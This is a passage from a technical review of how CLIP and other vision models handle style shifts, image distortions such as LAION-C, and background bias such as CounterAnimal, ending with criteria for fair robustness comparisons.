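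The researchers built training sets from ImageNet-Captions, DomainNet's photographs and different selections from DomainNet's other five styles. They wrote simple captions for the DomainNet pictures, half naming the style ("a sketch of a banana") and half not ("an image of a banana"). They chose 15 test classes, including banana, lion, penguin and traffic light. In each test, the model classified pictures of these 15 classes in one style, with all 345 DomainNet classes as possible answers. The training photographs always covered all the classes, and the selections compared within a style had nearly the same total size.

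| Training data in addition to the photographs | Clip art (%) | Infographics (%) | Paintings (%) | Doodles (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| the tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| the four other styles, and the tested style without the 15 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
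| all of the above, and the 15 classes in the tested style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on varied styles helped a lot on two of the five tests. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the model had not trained on DomainNet's sketches. Clip art and paintings contributed most of this gain, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognising clip art. Variety made no difference on paintings, perhaps because many are detailed enough to resemble photographs.

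The model with the most varied training still scored lower than one trained on the 15 classes in the tested style, by 9 points on clip art and 16 on sketches. When Kempf and colleagues gradually added pictures of those classes in the tested style, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number in every style except doodles, so adding only a few did not close the gap.

### When seeing part of a style is worse than seeing none

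The third and fourth rows of the table show that, surprisingly, training on sketches of 330 classes did not help a model recognise sketches of the remaining 15. Accuracy on those sketches was 2 points lower with this partial exposure than without it when the training data included the other styles, and practically unchanged when it did not. With photographs as the only other training data, partial exposure also lowered accuracy on clip art and on paintings by about 3 points. These are small effects from three training runs each, and partial exposure helped slightly in three of the ten comparisons.

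Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using style as a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of 330 classes, the model can learn to treat pencil lines as evidence for those classes and against the other 15. It may then label a sketched lion as a tiger because its training sketches include tigers but no lions. To test this, they replaced DomainNet's sketches with ImageNet-Sketch pictures that show none of the 345 classes. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the only other training data were photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when the other styles were also included. The increase to 36.9% closes about 70% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the best model in the table.

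Sketches of unrelated things therefore help, as long as they don't favour some of the possible answers over others. This probably also explains why CLIP lost little accuracy in the 2023 experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They had deleted web sketches close to those in the test but kept sketches of other subjects, much like those in the replacement set here. Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation kept CLIP's accuracy high in that experiment, but say further analysis is needed to rule out other causes.

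The pattern changed when the base was CC12M, a larger set of about 12 million web images with text. The model with the other styles and part of the tested one now did slightly better than the model without the tested style, by 2.6 points on clip art and 0.5 on sketches. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art pictures, so no model trained on it is new to either style. The supposedly photograph-only model reached 48.3% on sketches. Adding part of the sketch style without the other DomainNet styles still did harm, lowering that figure to 41.7%.

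Doodles were a different kind of failure. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes recognised about half of the new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the other 15. The captions were one possible cause, since including the word "doodle" encourages the model to keep doodles apart from other pictures. When Kempf and colleagues removed all the style names from the captions, the image vectors for doodles lay closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%. Doodles still activated different intermediate features inside the network, and they had fewer of a class's important neurons in common with other styles. The model seems to have learned to process doodles separately, which works for classes it has seen as doodles but prevents it from using what it learned from photographs to recognise doodles of other classes. The evidence for this comes from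 comparing styles, and no experiment has tested it by forcing the model to share more of its processing between them.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on labels from the same pictures. Like CLIP, these became more robust with more varied styles and suffered from partial exposure. CLIP was consistently more accurate on the tested styles, which the researchers attribute to its richer captions, though they did not vary the captions of the photographs to check this. The result is still some evidence for vision-language training, because the experiment controlled the styles in the data, but it used about half a million pictures and included no self-supervised model.

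### Images the model has learned well and images it has not

A model can learn little from a style even when that style is in its training data. CLIP's weak results on doodles of unseen classes are one example, and a web picture with a useless caption would be another. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) measured this for fine-tuned CLIP models on DomainBed, a group of five datasets that includes PACS, DomainNet and wildlife-camera pictures. In each dataset, a model is trained on several styles or places and tested on one that was left out.

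Closeness to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly in these tests. How well CLIP matched the image to its class name before fine-tuning was a much better predictor. Teterwak and colleagues call this match alignment and measure it as in zero-shot classification, by the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a text containing the correct class name. Fine-tuned models' accuracy was close to perfect on images with high alignment and could be close to zero on images with low alignment.

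Teterwak and colleagues used this number to split the test data. They discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, many of which were mislabeled, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if their alignment was at least 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was lower, choosing 0.21 because accuracy began to rise sharply there. The names are a little misleading because the split measures how well the model already connects an image with its label, and the training data may well include images similar to the "out-of-pretraining" ones.

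The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to the original model, partly by averaging weights. The upper bound is a model that also trained on pictures from the tested style or place.

| Model | Well aligned (%) | Poorly aligned (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
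| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Upper bound | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Plain fine-tuning lost 8 points on images that CLIP had already learned well and gained nothing on the rest. CLIPood beat zero-shot CLIP by 6 points on the well-learned images and by 9 on the rest, where it was still nearly 19 points below the upper bound. A combination of two older methods did just as well as CLIPood on the images CLIP had not learned well, at 57.2%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining and learn few general features from the new data.

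Some of the difference between the columns is expected. Images with low alignment are ones CLIP finds difficult, often because the labelled object is small or the scene is crowded, and the upper bound is lower for them too. The wildlife camera dataset also strongly affects the average. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood reaches 19.9% and the upper bound is 83.2%. Without that dataset, the gap between CLIPood and the upper bound is 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 points on poorly aligned ones. The conclusion still holds, but it is much weaker for everyday objects than the overall averages suggest.

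The split needs a text encoder, so it doesn't apply directly to self-supervised models such as DINOv2, which Teterwak and colleagues leave to later work. The split also depends on the model, because an image that one CLIP model has learned poorly may be easy for another, so scores on the harder half are comparable only between methods that start from the same encoder.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) ranked test datasets by how far they lie from ImageNet. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP lost more accuracy on the datasets further away. The paper describes this as consistent with domain contamination, since web pretraining had covered those styles and ImageNet's photographs did not. Kumar and colleagues' account of distorted features would predict a similar pattern, so the finding can't distinguish between the two explanations. As a remedy, the paper proposes fine-tuning CLIP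 to recognise an image's style while keeping that information out of its decision about the class.

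## From 2024: Test sets built for models trained on web data

Sketches are common among web images, so a good score on ImageNet-Sketch did not prove that CLIP could handle an unfamiliar style. Blur, noise and compression damage are common on the web too. From 2024, researchers tested web-trained models on a wider range of shifts, and some built new test sets for those models.

### Why the older sets lost force

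Strong models are hard to tell apart on some of the older test sets. On ImageNet-R, for example, the best vision-language, self-supervised and supervised models all score above 90%.

ImageNet-C tests robustness to unfamiliar damage only if the model has not trained on damaged pictures, which was a fair assumption for models trained on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web collection LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A model trained on LAION may therefore recognise a blurred dog because it has trained on blurred dogs. The models that Li and colleagues tested averaged close to or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy fell only slightly as the distortions grew stronger.

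### Where CLIP gains and where it doesn't

However, a model that has seen some blurred pictures won't necessarily score well on them. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares zero-shot CLIP models with supervised ImageNet models that use the same types of image encoder. The table shows two of the pairs.

| Encoder and training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
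|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 76.1 | 35.1 | 22.2 | 35.8 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 60.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/32, labels | 78.7 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4 | 69.3 | 42.4 | 43.6 | 40.3 |

CLIP leads on renditions and sketches but trails by more than ten points on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues call this gap a significant drop in robustness, but their CLIP models are also about 15 points less accurate on ImageNet itself, so the shift doesn't explain all of the gap.

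As a rough calculation, suppose accuracy under each shift follows ImageNet accuracy with a slope of 0.76 on the logit scale, the value that Crabbé and colleagues found for natural shifts. Starting from the supervised ResNet-50, the CLIP version should then score 26.5% on ImageNet-C and 23.2% on renditions. It actually scores 26.7% and 60.5%, respectively. CLIP's large advantage on renditions therefore doesn't extend to the computed damage in ImageNet-C, but CLIP isn't unusually fragile there either. Wang and colleagues likewise call the effective robustness of the two kinds of model comparable on this kind of shift.

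The result is much the same on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs that a computer program repainted in the style of paintings. The supervised ResNet-50 scores 20.2% and CLIP scores 12.7%, close to the 12.5% that the same calculation gives. CLIP does well on real paintings and cartoons, but evidently not on every image that looks painted.

The wording of the prompts made little difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP's hand-written prompts with ones learned on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 version gained 0.8 points on ImageNet-C. They also tested the models on pictures with the name of a wrong class written on them, where CLIP's accuracy was on average 34.7 points below that of the supervised models.

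They also checked for overlap between the test sets and YFCC, part of which OpenAI had used to train CLIP. After they removed test images that closely resembled YFCC pictures, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They conclude that overlap may explain part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Another possible explanation is that the removed images were typical and therefore easy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had ruled out this alternative in their own work by training new models.

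### Six distortions meant to be rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C. They looked for distortions too strange to occur often even in web data, and settled on six:

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each square of a grid with another picture of similar colour |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
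| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short line segments |
| Geometric shapes | covers it with circles, squares, stars and other shapes |
| Stickers | covers it with small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid |

The test applies each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which makes about 131,000 distorted images. The photographs are sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which lets people take the same test, since few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

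Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the distortions are rarer in LAION than those of ImageNet-C. One is the search described above, which found web pictures resembling ImageNet-C. Another is difficulty, because web-trained models that do well on ImageNet-C do much worse on LAION-C. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the image vectors of two collections:

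$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the vectors in each collection. With vectors from a CLIP encoder, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The difficulty argument is the weakest of the three, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections and can't show that LAION has no similar pictures. Photo mosaics and glitch art are familiar genres, so it is safer to call such pictures rare than absent. The distance was also measured only for LAION, and several of the tested models were trained on other collections.

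Li and colleagues tested whether the distorted images were still recognisable by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of the images keep enough information to identify the object. The experiment also shows that the benchmark would quickly lose its value if such images entered the training data.

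### Which models do best on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 models. The table lists some of them, with their accuracy on LAION-C averaged over all distortions and strengths. Every classifier in the table finished its training on ImageNet's labels, including those that began as CLIP models.

| Model | Training before the final ImageNet stage | ImageNet (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | hidden patches, then ImageNet-22k labels | 89.8 | 67.5 |
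| EVA-02, large | hidden patches, then ImageNet-22k labels | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L, OpenAI's CLIP | image-text pairs, then ImageNet-12k labels | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H, CLIP on LAION | image-text pairs, then ImageNet-12k labels | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP on LAION | image-text pairs | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| BEiT v2, large | hidden patches, then ImageNet-22k labels | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.5 | 47.1 |
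| ViT-B/32, CLIP on LAION | image-text pairs, then ImageNet-12k labels | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 81.2 | 19.9 |

Vision-language models don't keep their lead here. The two EVA models, which learned to predict the content of hidden image patches much like a masked autoencoder, beat the best CLIP model by about nine points. This isn't clear evidence for self-supervised training, because EVA learned to predict the vectors that a CLIP encoder gives to the hidden patches and so learned from text indirectly. BEiT v2, also trained on hidden patches, scores ten points below the best CLIP models.

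Two smaller models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy make a closer comparison. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels scores 10.7 points higher than the ViT-B/32 that began as a CLIP model, even though the ViT-B/32 was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs from the web. The ViT-B/32 divides each picture into larger patches, which may matter when a distortion leaves only small pieces of the object visible.

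All the CLIP classifiers in the comparison had been trained on ImageNet's labels, which usually removes part of CLIP's effective robustness, so zero-shot CLIP might lose less of its accuracy. The main results also include no DINO model, so they don't cover purely self-supervised training on web images.

LAION-C separates strong models more than the older test sets do. Among nine models pretrained on LAION, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other shifted sets. ImageNet-C scores are still a fair guide to which of two models will do better on LAION-C. Across 40 models, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on both tests.

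### Models that match or beat people

Nineteen students took a version of the test in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The next table compares the best student score for each distortion with the scores of the best classifier in the main results and two multimodal language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

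| Distortion | Best person (%) | Best classifier (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

Li and colleagues see these results as a turning point because people had clearly outperformed models in similar tests a few years earlier. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the last three distortions. People and the best classifiers performed similarly on mosaics, glitches and lines, and people outperformed every model on the strongest version of the lines.

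The stickers show why a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model recognizes objects better. At the highest strength, they cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models then classify the picture from what remains of the background. A model that labels a picture "boat" because it detects a patch of sea is using a spurious feature.

To see whether models make the same mistakes as people, Li and colleagues computed error consistency,

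$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right on 60% of the images, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Actual agreement of 0.70 would then give a $\kappa$ of 0.375. The models' values stayed below about 0.45, no higher than in the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues. The best models have become more accurate without coming to resemble people in which images they get wrong.

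The human scores also have limits as a reference. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people took each test and the "best person" differs between rows. Neither the students nor the classifiers had practiced with these distortions, but the students had a time limit, and the classifiers had trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures from the same source as the test photographs. It is fair to conclude that the best models can handle some strange distortions better than a person at a quick glance, but the results don't establish that the models see better in general.

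Averaged over all six distortions, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both beat the average student (47.0%) but scored slightly below the best-person average (55.2%) and well below the EVA classifiers. The two models chose from a written list of the 16 classes, whereas the classifiers used output layers trained on ImageNet, so the scores don't measure the quality of the image encoders alone. On stickers, GPT-4o's mistakes typically came from the small patches instead of the picture beneath them. It also labelled a mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly, and its explanation mentioned butterflies in the tiles. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about multimodal language models in 2026.

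### CounterAnimal and the choice of backgrounds

CounterAnimal, from *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), tests whether models rely on the background. It uses ordinary photographs, whereas LAION-C distorts whole pictures. The photographs show the same kinds of animals against backgrounds that suit CLIP ("Common") and backgrounds that don't ("Counter"). *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by more than five points from Common to Counter for every CLIP model in the original study.

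The photographs were chosen with the help of a CLIP model, so the set may exaggerate CLIP's weakness, just as ImageNet-A exaggerates the weakness of ResNets.

A made-up case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a CLIP model and an ImageNet model are equally sensitive to background. For each, accuracy varies from one background to the next with a standard deviation of 5 points, following a normal distribution. Someone photographs an animal against ten backgrounds and keeps the two on which CLIP does best and worst. The expected gap for CLIP is about 3.08 standard deviations, or 15.4 points. For the ImageNet model it is

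$$\text{gap}_{\text{ImageNet}} = \rho \times 15.4$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' ups and downs. With $\rho = 0.5$ the gap is only 7.7 points. CLIP would look twice as dependent on backgrounds, although the two models are equally sensitive. Choosing with the ImageNet model would reverse the result.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives some idea of how similar models are in this respect. It ranked the images in each class by how strongly spurious features appear in them, then measured how much accuracy each of 89 models lost between the top and the bottom of the ranking. The per-class losses of pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.69. Photographs chosen to lower one model's accuracy should therefore lower that of others too, though usually by less.

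The gaps appear across the whole family of CLIP models, so the chosen backgrounds affect more than the model used to select them. But those models have similar training data and the same kind of loss, so they may share its weaknesses. The objection therefore still applies to any comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models. CounterAnimal is more useful for showing that CLIP has such weaknesses, or for comparing one CLIP model with another. A fairer comparison would use each kind of model to select half the photographs and report results for each half separately.

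The background may not cause the whole gap. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* used OCCAM to isolate the object before classification, the gap stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H trained on DFN-5B, another filtered web collection. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked parts of the pictures and attributed the drops mainly to changes in viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. It also introduced COVAR, a dataset that systematically varies these factors for each kind of object.

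The ViT-H has a smaller gap than the ViT-L, but the two models differ in both size and training data, so comparing them can't show whether a bigger model or cleaner data narrows the gap. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling pictures of a class from misleading pictures with its spurious features. It also found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious features but less robust to ambiguous class names.

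CLIP relies on backgrounds even when the test images were not selected using a model. To make Waterbirds, researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds against water but 70.1% against land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% against land and 90.5% against water. CLIPpy, a vision-language model trained on 12 million image-text pairs compared with CLIP's 400 million, was less sensitive to the background, so training on more pairs does not by itself remove the problem.

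### Two tests from 2026

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on misleading text, ImageNet-A and computer-generated animal pictures. SigLIP 2 did best overall in classification and also held up well at outlining objects and answering questions about images.

The generated pictures came from prompts such as one describing two green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. A search algorithm varied the prompts over eight generations to raise the attack success rate,

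$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \frac{\text{pictures from prompt } p \text{ that the classifier gets wrong}}{\text{all pictures from prompt } p}$$

while a CLIP score checked that the pictures still matched their class. The figure given for CLIP on these pictures is 38.25%, apparently its accuracy. Jia and colleagues do not name the classifier that the search tried to fool. If it was a CLIP model, part of SigLIP 2's lead could come from the selection, as with CounterAnimal. That objection doesn't apply to ImageNet-A, where SigLIP 2 also did well, because the ResNet-50 that filtered it was not one of the 22 models.

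Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist deliberately altered images did worse than ordinary CLIP on most of these tests. Their accuracy was 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet models.

Among the multimodal language models that answered questions, those built on SigLIP 2 were the most stable. Versions of BLIP-2 with the language model FLAN-T5 were more robust to misleading text and generated pictures than versions with OPT. A multimodal language model's robustness therefore depends on its language model as well as its image encoder. SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in both its training data and its added self-supervised loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also includes no supervised or purely self-supervised models.

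In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including vision-language, self-supervised and supervised models. They used existing datasets for which other researchers had displayed photographs on a screen or printed them, then photographed them again, under 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions. In 86 of the 162 print conditions, average accuracy across the models was below 20%.

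Wei and colleagues follow each image instead of only comparing average accuracies. If $h$ is the share of images that a model gets right before the recapture and wrong after it, and $r$ is the share that goes the other way, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}} = h - r$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% may have started misclassifying 5% of the images and corrected none, or started misclassifying 15% and corrected 10%. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, but its result on any particular image is much less predictable in the second.

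They also asked whether cheap computed distortions can predict which images will fail in a real recapture. For each image, they averaged the probability of the correct class over 18 distorted copies:

$$U_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p_{i,c}$$

If two hypothetical dog photographs are both classified correctly with a probability of 0.95, but their averages under distortion are 0.85 and 0.40, the second is the one to print and test first. Testing the 20% of images with the lowest $U_i$ found 67% of the failures in mild screen conditions and 45% in mild print conditions. Choosing images by the model's confidence on the originals instead found 58% and 36%.

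Distortions like those in ImageNet-C still help identify fragile images under mild conditions, even for models that may have seen similar damage in training. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the ranking was close to chance. These figures are averages over all 44 classifiers, so they don't show which kind of training is most robust.

### What a fair comparison needs

A test of unfamiliar shifts must use shifts that are absent from the training data of every model compared. Otherwise, familiarity may give a web-trained model an advantage over an ImageNet model. The choice of test images must also not depend on one model's mistakes. The models need to classify images in the same way, because zero-shot CLIP and CLIP with an ImageNet-trained classifier can differ greatly under shift, as *Spuriosity Rankings* also found for spurious features. Human scores help distinguish images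 that only models fail to recognise from images that people can't recognise either.

| Test | Shift absent from all training sets | Selection independent of the contestants | Common way of classifying | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 2024 pilot study | no | yes | no, CLIP was zero-shot | no |
| LAION-C | likely rare in LAION, unchecked elsewhere | mostly | yes, except for multimodal language models | yes |
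| CounterAnimal | no | no | yes, among zero-shot CLIP models | no |
| ImageNet-A, April 2026 | no | yes | yes, zero-shot | yes, about 90% |
| Generated animals, April 2026 | unknown | unclear | yes, zero-shot | no |
| Screen and print recaptures, September 2026 | unknown | yes, for the grouping of conditions | apparently not | no, review of labels pending |

LAION-C comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It only partly meets the second, because Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions at a level where either people or a ViT-B model did no better than chance. Testing DINOv3 and other self-supervised encoders on it, all with the same kind of classifier, would fill the largest gap in its results.

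Fitting a linear probe to every frozen encoder treats the three kinds of model alike, but it removes some of the robustness that CLIP has when it classifies from text. Adding a text encoder to each model, as LiT does, would allow zero-shot tests of all three, but the text encoders would have to be trained on captions. Reporting results from both methods would show how much of a model's advantage depends on the classifier.
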